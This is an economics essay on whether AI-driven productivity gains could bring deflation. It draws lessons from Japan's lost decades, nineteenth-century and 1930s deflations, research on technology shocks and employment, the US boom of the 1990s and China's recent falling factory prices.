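Some observers now think AI could do most work sooner than they previously expected. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

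Two researchers discussed the same question later that month in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself without much more computing power or new data from the real world. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify high confidence.

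The METR assessment makes such a loop more plausible but does not settle the question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that doubling the speed of AI progress without running short of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks in research. Computing power could still become a limit later. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that a growth model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

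Success in AI research would not transform the economy at once. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no single milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Firms would still have to reorganise, and the machines that replace physical labour would have to be built.

The timing of AI's gains affects prices as well as jobs. Suppose total spending (nominal GDP) grows by 4% a year and output would grow by 2% without AI, leaving inflation at 2%. If the 23% gain from the earlier example arrived evenly over the 14 years to 2040, it would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to output growth and lower inflation to about 0.5%. If it arrived over three years, it would add about 7 points a year, and prices would fall by about 5% a year unless spending grew faster.

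## Japan's deflation and what it can teach

Japan's deflation was the longest in any large rich economy since the Second World War, but it was much slower than a 5% annual fall in prices would be. Watanabe and Watanabe found in *Why Has Japan Failed to Escape from Deflation?* (2017) that from the mid-1990s consumer prices there never fell by much more than 2% in a year. Japan still took almost two decades to stop the decline and almost three to get inflation back to 2%.

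### From boom to deflation

In the second half of the 1980s, Japanese firms borrowed heavily to buy land, shares and equipment because they expected fast growth to continue. Share prices tripled in four years. The Bank of Japan started raising interest rates in 1989, and by the summer of 1992 shares had lost about 60% of their value. Land prices in the six largest cities fell more slowly, but by 2005 they were down about three-quarters.

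Banks had accepted that land as security for their loans. They put off admitting their losses for years, but in November 1997 Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Yamaichi Securities, one of the country's four biggest brokers, collapsed. The government nationalised two other large lenders in 1998. Growth had already slowed from an average of 3.7% a year between 1981 and 1992 to 1.4% between 1993 and 1997, according to Krugman's *It's Baaack* (1998).

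How much prices fell depends on the measure. Consumer prices dropped by less than 4% in total between 1998 and 2012. The GDP deflator, the average price of everything a country produces, fell by about 1% a year over a similar period, or roughly 15% in total. The deflator excludes imports, so it fell when imported oil became more expensive and Japanese firms could not pass on the cost, even though consumers paid no less. It also gives more weight to machinery, which was getting cheaper. Average pay per worker fell by more than a tenth between 1997 and 2012, partly because firms hired more part-timers.

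Unemployment rose from 2.1% in 1991 to about 5.5% in 2002, which was high for Japan but ordinary for a rich country. Nominal GDP, the income from which people and governments repay their debts, rose by only 4% in total between 2000 and 2019, as the Bank of Japan's governor noted in a speech (Ueda 2024, *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*). Government debt grew from about two-thirds of annual GDP in 1990 to more than twice GDP by 2012.

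Production held up better than these figures suggest, because Japan had fewer and fewer people of working age. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, compared its growth with that of other rich countries:

| Average yearly growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.83% | 2.58% |
| GDP per person | 0.76% | 1.63% |
| GDP per adult aged 15 to 64 | 1.39% | 1.65% |
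| GDP per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% |
| Number of adults aged 15 to 64 | −0.54% | 0.91% |

From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew slightly more in Japan than in the United States, by 31.9% against 29.5%. But 1998 was a recession year in Japan, so starting there makes its growth look stronger. The yearly averages imply that between 1991 and 1998 the same measure rose by about 12% in Japan and 22% in the United States.

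The measure also overstates Japan's performance because it counts what people over 64 produce but not the people themselves. About a quarter of that age group worked in 1991, and about the same share did in 2019, but the group more than doubled in size. Output per hour avoids this problem, and by that measure Japan still fell only slightly behind.

Japan therefore lost the most ground in the 1990s, while property prices were collapsing and consumer prices were roughly flat. Once consumer prices were falling steadily, output per working-age adult grew at a normal pace. This matches Borio and colleagues' finding, across many countries, that falling property prices do more harm than falling consumer prices. The Tokyo Foundation's *A Consideration of Two Virtuous Cycles* argues that deflation of 5% or 10% a year would bankrupt many borrowers, but that Japan's was less than 0.5% a year.

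### Weak demand or slow productivity?

Krugman argued that Japan was short of demand because it was in a liquidity trap. Its short-term interest rate had been below 1% since 1995, and extra money had no effect because people were as happy to hold cash as bonds. Between 1994 and 1997 the Bank of Japan increased the monetary base (cash plus bank reserves) by 26%, but bank lending grew by only 1%.

In theory, printing enough money always raises prices if people expect the central bank to leave it in circulation. Expected inflation would then lower the real interest rate, even with the central bank's own rate close to zero. But people trusted the Bank of Japan to keep prices stable, so they assumed it would withdraw the extra money as soon as prices rose. Krugman concluded that the bank had to "credibly promise to be irresponsible", meaning it had to convince people that it would let prices keep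 rising.

Krugman also estimated how much inflation Japan needed. After some government stimulus and a clean-up of the banks, output might still be 4% to 5% below potential. In models of the US economy, raising output by 1% took a fall of about 0.75 points in long-term interest rates, so closing that gap would require real rates to fall by 3 to 3.75 points. Krugman rounded this up to 4% inflation for 15 years, and presented it as a starting point for research rather than a serious target.

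The case for a demand shortage depends on how far output was below potential. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the gap at only 1.2% in 1997, while Krugman thought it was more than 5%. In the 1980s, unemployment had fallen by one point with each extra 6% of growth. By 1997 it was 0.9 points above its earlier average, which at the same ratio implies a gap of more than 5%. The OECD may have mistaken weak demand for a loss of capacity when it cut its estimate of potential growth from 3% to 1.6% a year during the slump.

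A rival explanation is that capacity had stopped growing quickly. Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, blamed low productivity growth for the lost decade. In a preliminary version (2000), they estimated that TFP growth had dropped from 2.0% a year between 1984 and 1991 to 0.3% afterwards. A new labour law had also helped to shorten the working week from 44 hours to 40. A standard growth model with these changes, but without a credit crunch, predicted that firms would have more capital for each unit of output and earn a lower return on it, as they did. The return fell from 6% to less than 3%.

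Weak demand may have caused some of that productivity slowdown. Japanese firms often kept staff they did not need, and idle employees lower measured productivity. The theory also doesn't explain the deflation, because prices should rise if an economy loses capacity while spending stays the same.

The two explanations are compatible if slower growth lowered r* to a level the central bank could not reach. Japan would then have had both a real loss of growth and a shortage of demand. Krugman also suspected that slower potential growth partly caused the investment slump.

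### Debts, banks and ageing

Richard Koo, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, offers another reason low interest rates did so little. Suppose a firm borrowed 80 to buy land for 100, and the land is now worth 40. The firm still makes money from its ordinary business, but it owes twice what the land is worth. Its managers will use all their spare cash to repay the loan and won't borrow more, even at zero interest. When thousands of firms do this at once, total income falls unless someone else borrows and spends what they save. Koo credits government borrowing with preventing a depression.

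The evidence supports this for the 1990s. Hayashi and Prescott, who reject most demand-based explanations, also concluded that bank lending collapsed because firms wanted fewer loans. But Ryozo Himino, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, says in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* (2025) that firms had largely dealt with their excess debts by the 2000s. Prices kept falling for years after that, and firms kept saving more than they invested, probably out of caution and because they saw little growth ahead.

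Many economists put more blame on the banks, whose bad loans were commonly estimated in 1998 at about a trillion dollars. Krugman doubted that the bad loans had caused the slump. A nearly bankrupt bank with state-guaranteed deposits tends to lend too much, because taxpayers bear the losses if its risky loans fail. Two Japanese credit cooperatives expanded their lending rapidly in the two years before they failed in 1994. Reports of a credit squeeze became common only after October 1997, when the government announced stricter capital rules and banks cut their lending to meet them.

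Bad banks could still do harm by lending to the wrong firms. The economists Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated that in the early 2000s, cheap bank credit was keeping alive about 30% of listed firms in the industries they studied. Such firms tied up workers and kept selling at low prices, which made it harder for better firms to grow. This helps explain both slow productivity growth and weak prices. It isn't a full explanation, because productivity growth also dropped within individual large manufacturers.

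Ageing slowed Japan's total growth and probably made firms less willing to invest at home, but it does not explain deflation well on its own. Annual births have fallen from about 1.2 million in the late 1990s to 0.7 million, according to Himino, yet prices are now rising. A shrinking workforce can even raise inflation once employers compete for scarce staff.

### Prices and wages that stopped moving

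None of these causes explains why the deflation was so mild and lasted so long. Inflation normally falls when unemployment rises, a relationship known as the Phillips curve, but in Japan this link almost disappeared. Watanabe and Watanabe report that after 2000, unemployment moved between 3.9% and 5.4% while consumer price inflation stayed between −1.4% and 1.4%. In the New Keynesian equation for prices, this corresponds to a very small λ, which measures how strongly costs affect inflation.

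They found the reason in the 588 goods and services that make up the consumer price index. In the 1970s, items whose prices had changed by less than half a percent in a year made up only 10% to 20% of the index by weight. By 1999 their share was 55%, and it stayed high. The most common price change in Japan was zero, compared with an increase of about 2% a year in the United States and other countries.

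The habit of leaving prices unchanged can sustain itself. When inflation is 5%, a shop that leaves its prices alone for a year falls 5% behind its rivals. When inflation is zero, it loses almost nothing and avoids printing new price lists and upsetting customers. Sticky prices protected Japan from a deflationary spiral because weak demand hardly lowered them, but this stickiness also made it very hard for strong demand to raise them. Watanabe estimates that reaching 2% inflation in two years through demand alone would have required the economy to grow 6.3% a year.

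Wages followed a similar pattern. Employers resisted pay cuts until the late 1990s but became more willing to make them after 1998. Ueda says firms and workers put keeping jobs first, even if that meant lower pay. This prevented a sharp rise in unemployment but held back household income. Labour productivity grew about as fast as in most other rich countries, though not as fast as in the United States. Real wages grew more slowly than productivity, consumers spent cautiously, and firms had little reason to expand at home.

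Ueda attributes the gap between productivity and real wages only partly to a fall in labour's share of income. Japan also lost income to other countries because it had to pay more for imported energy and raw materials while its exporters were cutting their prices.

### What policy achieved

The Bank of Japan cut its rate to almost zero in early 1999 and raised it again in August 2000, although prices were still falling. A global technology slump forced the Bank to reverse the decision. In March 2001 it began quantitative easing, buying bonds and other assets with newly created money, and promised to continue until consumer prices had stopped falling for good. It ended the programme in March 2006 and raised its rate in July, but a revision of the price index the next month showed that inflation was closer to zero than the Bank had thought. Hayashi and Koeda's *Exiting from QE* dates Japan's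 return to zero rates to December 2008.

If Krugman's theory is right, these early exits did more damage than a quarter-point rate increase normally would, because they confirmed that the Bank would tighten as soon as it could. The promises were also too modest, because a central bank that promises to keep its rate at zero only until inflation reaches zero gives people reason to expect zero inflation. The real rate then can't go below zero, and Japan may have needed it to.

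Fiscal policy was inconsistent too. From 1992 the government repeatedly launched spending programmes and then pulled back. In April 1997 it raised the sales tax from 3% to 5%, and growth fell from 3.9% in 1996 to 0.9% in 1997. The tax rise probably contributed, but the Asian financial crisis and Japan's own bank failures struck in the same months. Krugman thought closing the gap with deficits alone would take more borrowing, for longer, than politicians would accept.

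The biggest effort began in 2013, when the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to reach 2% inflation within two years by doubling the monetary base. The yen fell from 78 to the dollar in 2012 to 125 in 2015, which made imports more expensive, and inflation reached 1.5% by April 2014. That month the government raised the sales tax again, from 5% to 8%. Consumer demand fell, and by October inflation was below 1%, excluding the tax increase. By 2014, prices were rising for only 16% of the items whose prices had been flat in 2012, according to Watanabe and Watanabe.

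In 2016 the Bank went further by charging banks 0.1% on some of their reserves. It also began yield curve control, buying as many government bonds as it took to hold the ten-year interest rate near zero. By September 2024 it held 569 trillion yen of government bonds, more than half of the total, according to Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024). The government raised the sales tax again, to 10%, in 2019.

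In December 2024 the Bank of Japan published a review of its policies over 25 years. *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025), written for the review, simulated what would have happened without the measures that began in 2013, using the Bank's model of the economy. It estimated that the measures raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average up to mid-2023, and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Without them, prices could have fallen from 2016 until about 2022, according to research by Bank economists that The Japan Times (2024) described.

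These gains are modest for such a large programme, and the estimates come from the Bank's own staff. They also depend on assumptions about what interest rates and expectations would have been without the programme, which nobody can observe. Still, the Bank itself concluded that such measures could not anchor inflation at 2% or replace ordinary interest rate cuts (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*). Japan's experience suggests that bond buying can stop a mild deflation but may not restore normal inflation once people have stopped expecting it.

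### How inflation came back

Inflation returned in 2022 mainly because imports became much more expensive. Energy and food prices rose around the world, and the yen fell as other central banks raised interest rates. Consumer prices excluding fresh food were 4% higher in December 2022 than a year earlier. A jump in import prices had also raised inflation to 1.4% in 2008, but inflation faded within a year.

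The later shock lasted longer and hit an economy short of workers. During the 2010s, many women and older people had taken jobs, which kept wages down even as demand for labour grew. By 2022, fewer of them were left to hire. In a Bank of Japan survey from early 2024, more than 80% of firms said it had become easier to pass on higher costs, and about 90% said they had become more willing to raise wages, according to Ueda. Unions won average pay rises of more than 5% in the spring wage rounds of both 2024 and 2025, the largest in over 30 years.

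Inflation recovered in Japan in 2022, when nearly all firms faced higher costs at once, so each could raise prices without losing customers to rivals that did not. The population was still ageing, and productivity growth had not suddenly improved. The recovery therefore fits the view that people's habits and expectations had prolonged the deflation, though scarce labour also helped raise inflation.

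Higher prices have not made Japanese households feel richer. In a December 2025 survey, 78% of people in Japan expected their real wages to fall and only 4% expected them to rise, compared with 51% and 13% in Britain. Tsutomu Watanabe, who reports these results in The Star's *Why Japan wage growth matters more than prices* (2026), thinks workers do not expect further raises because their pay was flat for decades.

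The Bank of Japan has gradually returned to ordinary policy. It abandoned negative rates in March 2024 and raised its rate to 1%, the highest in 31 years, in June 2026 (Japan Herald, *Japan's central bank hikes policy rate to 31-year high of 1.0%*). *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that the rate had reached 1.25% by 30 October, when the Bank's board voted eight to one to keep it there. Markets put the chance of another rise on 18 December at about 75% (EconoTimes, *Ueda Leaves BOJ December Decision Open*, 2026).

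With underlying inflation close to 2%, the real rate is still about −0.75%. Japan has therefore escaped deflation without showing that its r* is clearly positive. Krugman's remedy assumed that r* would eventually return to normal, but in a later reassessment, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he questioned that assumption and noted that Japan's healthy employment depended on continuing government deficits.

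### How far the comparison with AI goes

Japan's experience gives little support to the idea that a technology boom causes deflation, because Japan did not have such a boom. Ueda lists cheap imports and advances in information technology among the forces that held prices down, but other rich countries bought the same imports and computers and kept inflation above zero. The main difference was the collapse in Japan's demand and growth expectations.

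Slower potential growth was also one reason rate cuts stopped working in Japan, according to Himino. Faster growth from AI should instead raise r*, as long as households and firms expect to share in it.

Japan is a closer match for an AI boom that disappoints. Its firms borrowed and built in the 1980s for growth that did not come, and the boom may have hidden that ageing was already weakening demand. Large AI companies have also borrowed to build ahead of demand. But they earn more from their existing businesses than Japan's property speculators did, and their loans do not depend on land prices.

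Japan fell into deflation quickly, which is a warning for other countries. In the data Krugman used, inflation was 2.7% in 1991, and prices were falling by 1995. Short-term interest rates fell from 7.7% in 1990 to 0.6% in 1996, a bigger cut than the Fed could make in late 2026 with its rate just under 4%. Economists at the Fed concluded in 2002 that hardly any forecasters had seen the deflation coming, and that cutting rates by two more points before early 1995 could probably have prevented it. A central bank with ample room to cut can still end up at the lower bound if it waits too long.

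Japan also shows how productivity gains can fail to raise consumption. Its firms became more efficient by cutting costs, but pay lagged productivity and households spent little. AI could produce the same pattern on a larger scale if firms use it mainly to save on labour. In countries where employers lay people off more readily, unemployment would probably rise more than it did in Japan, and workers who kept their jobs might avoid lower pay.

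Prices might also behave differently than they did in Japan. Most firms in the United States are used to raising prices every year, and software makes it easier to change them often. If AI caused a shortage of demand, inflation could therefore fall faster than it did in Japan, but it could also rise again faster when demand strengthened. Japanese firms got used to leaving prices unchanged after years of near-zero inflation, which is a reason for central banks to react before mild deflation becomes normal.

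Policymakers would have to recognise a demand shortage before they could respond to it. The OECD may have underestimated Japan's output gap because it took weak output as a sign of slow potential growth. With AI, statisticians could underestimate the gap if potential growth sped up before they noticed. If potential output grew by 5% a year and statisticians still assumed 2%, an economy growing at 3% would seem to be overheating while it was falling further below its potential.

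## Other deflations and earlier technology booms

Japan's deflation followed a property crash, so it may be a poor guide to falling prices with other causes. In larger samples of deflations, output usually kept growing while prices fell, with the 1930s as the major exception. But nearly all of those deflations happened before the Second World War, when money, wages and debts worked differently.

### How often deflation came with a slump

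*Deflation and Depression* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2004) compares inflation with output growth in 17 countries over more than 100 years. It divides each country's history into five-year periods, and counts a period as a deflation if prices fell on average and as a depression if output fell on average.

Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*, an article from a libertarian institute, reports their counts. Between 1929 and 1934, all 16 countries with data had deflation, and eight also had a depression. In the other periods, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression, and 21 of 29 depressions came without deflation.

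Outside the 1930s, depressions accompanied 11% of deflations. The data cover a century for each country, so there must have been roughly 250 or more periods without deflation, and depressions occurred in at most about 8% of those. The difference is small. Across all periods, including the 1930s, inflation one percentage point lower was associated with growth only 0.08 points lower, and after the Second World War the link disappeared.

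But Atkeson and Kehoe count a period as a depression only if output shrinks on average over five years. Japan's lost decades would not qualify, and neither would an economy that grew by 1% a year when it could have grown by 5%. The study therefore offers little evidence about stagnation, which is what people fear from AI. Atkeson and Kehoe also acknowledge that they didn't control for other influences on growth.

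Mises Daily goes further and calculates that an economy would still grow with deflation of 30% a year. Most recorded deflations were far slower, so the data can't support that claim. The data also provide little evidence about the 8% annual fall in prices in Bloch's AI boom.

Borio and colleagues measured growth itself, which makes their study more useful for detecting stagnation. They compared years of rising and falling consumer prices in 38 economies:

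| Period | Deflation years in sample | Growth per person, deflation years | Growth per person, inflation years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 294 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1938 | 240 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 129 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| All years | 663 | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The gap of 1.2 points across all years is partly due to timing, because nearly half of the deflation years fell before 1914, when growth was slow whether prices rose or fell. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the 1930s.

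Borio and colleagues also studied economic growth after consumer prices, property prices and share prices peaked and began a long decline. After a peak in property prices, output per person grew by about 10 percentage points less over five years than in the five years before. Peaks in share prices had a similar effect. Once the researchers accounted for both kinds of peak, peaks in consumer prices had no clear effect on growth, even between the world wars.

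One reason may be the size of the losses. In the 2008 crisis, Americans lost about $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares. Borio and colleagues calculate that if consumer prices had fallen by 1% a year for three years, the real value of public and private debt would have risen by only about $1.1 trillion. Lenders would also have gained what borrowers lost, whereas a crash in house prices makes owners poorer without making anyone else equally richer.

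Property prices may also fall because people expect a slump, so the crash may not have caused the full 10 points. Even so, an AI boom that ends in a collapse of share prices could do more damage than a slow decline in the prices of groceries and software.

### Growth with falling prices, 1873 to 1896

The longest peacetime deflation of modern times began after the financial panic of 1873 and lasted until about 1896. Prices fell by 1% to 3% a year in most countries, while railways, steel and steamships made production and transport much cheaper. Output grew despite several severe recessions, particularly in the early 1890s. Most historians now describe the period as deflation without depression, though earlier historians called it a great depression.

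Most large economies were on the gold standard by then, which tied the amount of money to the stock of gold. World gold production was roughly constant from 1870 to 1890, while economies kept growing. Money became scarce relative to goods, which pushed prices down. New mines, especially in South Africa, then increased the supply of gold, and prices rose from the mid-1890s until the First World War.

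Bordo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scarce money and cheaper production in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. They used a statistical model to attribute unexpected changes in prices, output and money to money shocks, supply shocks and other demand shocks. Money shocks explained nearly all the movement in prices around their trend, and supply shocks explained most of the movement in output. The results were similar when they used only the deflationary years up to 1896.

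Bordo and colleagues call the deflation "primarily good" mainly because it did little harm to output, rather than because technology made everything cheaper.

Their method may also understate how much technology lowered prices. It assumes that a supply shock can't change prices permanently, because a country with cheaper goods would export more, receive gold in return and see its prices rise again. This works for one country, but when production becomes cheaper everywhere at once, one country can gain gold only if another loses it, and prices can stay low. Bordo and colleagues found that supply shocks were correlated across the three countries, so the model could misclassify a shared productivity gain as a shortage of money. Productivity gains from AI would also be shared across countries.

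Other work on the period is less reassuring. Bordo and Redish found that money shocks played a larger role in output in Canada than in the United States. *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, a later study of 1880 to 1914, found both good and bad deflation in the United States.

Many people who lived through the deflation hated it. American farmers believed that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of what they bought. Bordo and colleagues note that workers did not feel compensated for lower money wages, even when prices had fallen more than wages. They cite Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's comparison of two decades in the United States. In the 1870s, the money supply grew faster than the workforce, so money wages could rise while prices fell. In the 1880s, the money supply grew more slowly than the workforce, money wages declined, and labour unrest increased.

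### From the boom of the 1920s to the Great Depression

The Great Depression also followed a period of fast technological progress. In the 1920s, American factories switched to electric power and mass production. Productivity grew strongly, inflation was low or negative, and interest rates were low. Credit, house prices and share prices surged, but inflation gave little warning of trouble because cheaper production was holding down the prices of goods.

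Then demand collapsed. Between 1929 and 1933, US output fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter, while unemployment rose from 3% to 25%, according to Borio and colleagues. Hourly manufacturing pay fell by only about a fifth, so an hour of work became roughly 5% more expensive relative to consumer prices. Bordo and colleagues report that many economists blame such slow wage adjustment for the severity of the slump. In the late nineteenth century, by contrast, firms had responded to scarce money mostly by lowering prices, with little loss of output.

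Falling prices alone don't explain the damage, because other countries had nearly as much deflation and much smaller slumps:

| Change, 1929–1933 | United States | Median of 15 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | almost −33% | about −7% |
| Consumer prices | almost −25% | about −18% |

By 1938, output per person in the median country was 12% above its 1929 level, while in the United States it was still 11% below. Waves of bank failures made the American slump worse. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that countries that left the gold standard early recovered sooner, because they could let the money supply and prices rise again.

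The experience of the 1920s suggests that a central bank that watches only consumer prices during an AI boom could miss a dangerous rise in debt and share prices. A deflation that begins with cheaper production could also become much worse once spending collapses.

### How well the old evidence applies today

Only four of the 66 persistent deflations that Borio and colleagues identified began after the Second World War. Two were in Japan, and the others were in mainland China and Hong Kong. The other post-war deflations were short, lasting a year and a half on average. Growth was slightly higher in post-war deflation years, but that is weak evidence about the effects of a decade-long deflation.

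Wages may also respond differently now. Bordo and colleagues found that before 1914 a fall in spending reduced prices much more than output. If employers today are slower to cut pay, the same fall in spending would eliminate more jobs. Households in the nineteenth century had little experience of steady inflation, whereas people negotiating wages and loans today usually expect prices to rise by about 2% a year, so even zero inflation would make debts harder to repay than borrowers expected.

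Debt is now much higher. In the data of Borio and colleagues, public and private debt were close to record levels relative to GDP by 2013. Their finding that debt had not made falling consumer prices more harmful is uncertain, because their interwar sample contained only five usable peaks in consumer prices after they left out the war years. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real effect.

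There is also reason for optimism, because a modern central bank can create more money when output grows, as long as interest rates are above the lower bound or its other tools work. Under the gold standard, no central bank could simply do that. The nineteenth century is therefore evidence that mild deflation can be harmless, but not that a productivity boom has to cause deflation.

### What better technology does to employment

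Economists have also identified improvements in technology and tracked what happened to jobs afterward. The economist Karl Whelan describes this as an important test between two schools of thought. In standard real business cycle models, where prices adjust immediately, better technology makes work more rewarding, so people work more hours. In Keynesian models, where spending limits output, hours can fall for a while.

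A firm whose staff become more productive needs fewer hours of work if its orders don't grow. Hours recover once lower prices, higher incomes or lower interest rates bring in more orders.

Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, tested this by assuming that only technology can change labour productivity permanently. He therefore treated lasting changes in productivity as technology shocks and attributed temporary ones to other causes. He found a persistent decline in hours worked after technology improved, both in the United States and in most of the other G7 countries.

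The assumption is open to question, because a lasting change in taxes on capital could also change productivity permanently. In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball avoided it by measuring technology directly from US industry data for 1949 to 1996, correcting for how hard firms worked their staff and machines. In the first year after an improvement in technology, output hardly changed, while hours worked and business investment fell. Output then rose strongly over the next few years as hours and investment recovered.

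In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?* (2003), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson used Galí's assumption about productivity but found that hours rose. The results differed because of how they treated the data on hours. Galí used the quarterly change in hours, which suits a series that can drift without limit. Christiano and colleagues used the level of hours per person, because nobody can work more than 24 hours a day and the series should eventually return to a normal level.

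Their argument is sensible, but slow movements in the data can bias their estimates. US productivity growth was high until the early 1970s, low until the mid-1990s and then high again. Hours per person also moved slowly over those decades, partly because more women took jobs. This overlap can appear in the estimates as an effect of technology on hours. Fernald showed in 2007 that once the model allows for the breaks in productivity growth, hours fall at first however economists treat the hours data. The evidence therefore favours a temporary fall, although its size and length remain uncertain.

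If technology raises potential output and the central bank cuts interest rates enough for spending to match, firms have no reason to reduce hours. Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés found in 2003 that the Fed came close to doing this after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Before then, the Fed held output too steady when technology improved, so hours and inflation fell more than necessary.

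These studies cover ordinary improvements, which were small compared with what some forecasters expect from AI. If productivity rose by 5% in a year and output again hardly changed at first, firms would need about 5% less labour for a time. A central bank could probably reduce the damage by cutting rates, but it would have to recognise the gain quickly.

### Cheap industries in an inflationary economy

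When an industry's productivity grows fast, its products tend to become cheaper relative to others. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (September 2026) found that producer price inflation had declined in industries with unusually strong productivity growth, relative to other industries. Some of these booms coincided with new technologies.

A relative decline in inflation does not mean that prices fell. If prices rise by 1% a year in industries with fast productivity growth and by 4% in the rest, the fast industries' products become cheaper relative to the others, but everything costs more than it did a year earlier. If inflation were 5 points lower everywhere, the economy would have deflation, but the difference between the industries would still be 3 points. Comparisons between industries leave out whatever affects all of them equally, including most of what a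 central bank does, so they can show which prices technology pushes down relative to others, but not what happens to the average.

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) reports that faster productivity growth was driving US economic growth while consumer prices in July 2026 were 3.7% higher than a year earlier.

Higher productivity can also offset other costs without lowering prices. Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026) describes a study of US industries that faced higher costs from import tariffs in 2025. Their labour productivity also grew faster, so they could pass on less of the cost. With this offset included, tariffs added only about half a percentage point to core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy. Research at the New York Fed found stronger effects on consumers, so the size of the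 offset is disputed.

Those firms became more productive partly by cutting hours while keeping output steady, which resembles Galí's result. That part of the gain does not by itself add to the economy's output.

### The American boom of the 1990s

The United States in the late 1990s came closest to the broad prosperity that optimists expect from AI. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 to nearly 3% in the second half of the 1990s, as firms invested in computers and software. Unemployment fell from more than 7.5% in 1992 to 4.7% in December 1997, and to about 4% in 2000. Real wages rose even for low-paid workers.

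Consumer prices kept rising during the productivity boom of the 1990s. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) shows that consumer price inflation stayed around 3% for most of 1996, while core inflation drifted lower during 1996 and 1997. The Fed raised its rate only slightly in this period, but falling inflation pushed the real rate up to about 3% in 1997. Spending kept growing despite the higher real rate, which suggests that the neutral real rate (r*) was high.

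Besides productivity, Garner's *An Inflation Report for 1999* credits strong import competition and ample industrial capacity in the US and abroad with holding prices down. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, many countries were selling goods cheaply because demand at home was weak, so some of the low US inflation came from other countries' slumps.

The 1990s productivity boom was hard to see at first. Early figures showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% in the following year. Revised data show that it rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. An economist who trusted the early figures would have concluded that the economy was running out of capacity, when its potential was growing faster.

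Rising share prices later encouraged more spending. Kliesen and Anderson studied how the Fed learned about the boom and conclude that policymakers first welcomed the productivity gains but later saw them as a threat, because demand seemed to be growing too fast.

The aftermath of the boom is at least as relevant to AI. Technology shares crashed in 2000, firms cut investment, and a recession began in March 2001. Productivity still grew by more than 3% a year in 2002 and 2003, because firms were learning to use the equipment they had bought. Spending was weak, so they could meet demand with fewer people, and employment kept falling until the summer of 2003, almost two years after the recession ended. Core consumer price inflation dropped to about 1%.

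The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1%. Bordo and colleagues recall that it became concerned about deflation in May 2003. There was no general fall in prices, and strong growth returned, helped by a housing boom that ended in the crisis of 2008. The end of an investment boom can thus combine rising productivity, job losses and disinflation, but in this case 5.5 points of rate cuts were enough to prevent deflation.

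### China's falling prices

China is the closest recent example of an economy in which industry grew quickly, households spent cautiously and prices fell. According to its National Bureau of Statistics, real GDP grew by about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025, and industrial output grew by almost 6% in 2025. But nominal GDP grew by only about 4% that year, so the average price of everything the country produced fell by about 1%, the third annual fall in a row.

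| China, annual change | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Producer prices | −3.0% | −2.2% | −2.6% |

Consumer prices were flat, so the deflation was mostly in factory prices. Higher energy prices in 2026 make the trend harder to interpret, because expensive oil raises a price index even if households buy no more than before.

China's long housing boom ended in 2021, when the government restricted lending to developers and several ran out of money. By 2025, sales of new buildings, measured by floor area, had fallen by about half. Property was the main form of wealth for most Chinese families, so they became poorer and more careful with money. The slump also left steel, cement and glass factories with too few customers.

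**Overcapacity.** As China's property sector shrank, banks and local governments directed more money into manufacturing. Many firms built factories for the same products, including solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The price of solar panels roughly halved in 2023. Industrial profits fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024, which suggests that firms were cutting prices because they had too much capacity, not only because their costs had fallen. In 2025 the government began a campaign against price wars.

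China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of those installed worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Robots lowered the cost of making many goods and probably reduced demand for factory workers. But China had been installing them rapidly for a decade before prices began to fall, and producer prices also fell in industries such as cement, where the main change was the loss of customers.

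In 2019, before the deflation, output grew by about 6% and nominal GDP by more than 7%, so prices rose. If better technology had caused the later deflation, output growth should have accelerated, but it slowed to 5%, and nominal GDP growth slowed to 4%. Weak demand is therefore the better explanation for the fall in the general price level, and property was probably the biggest cause of that weakness. Overcapacity and automation help to explain why prices fell most in manufacturing.

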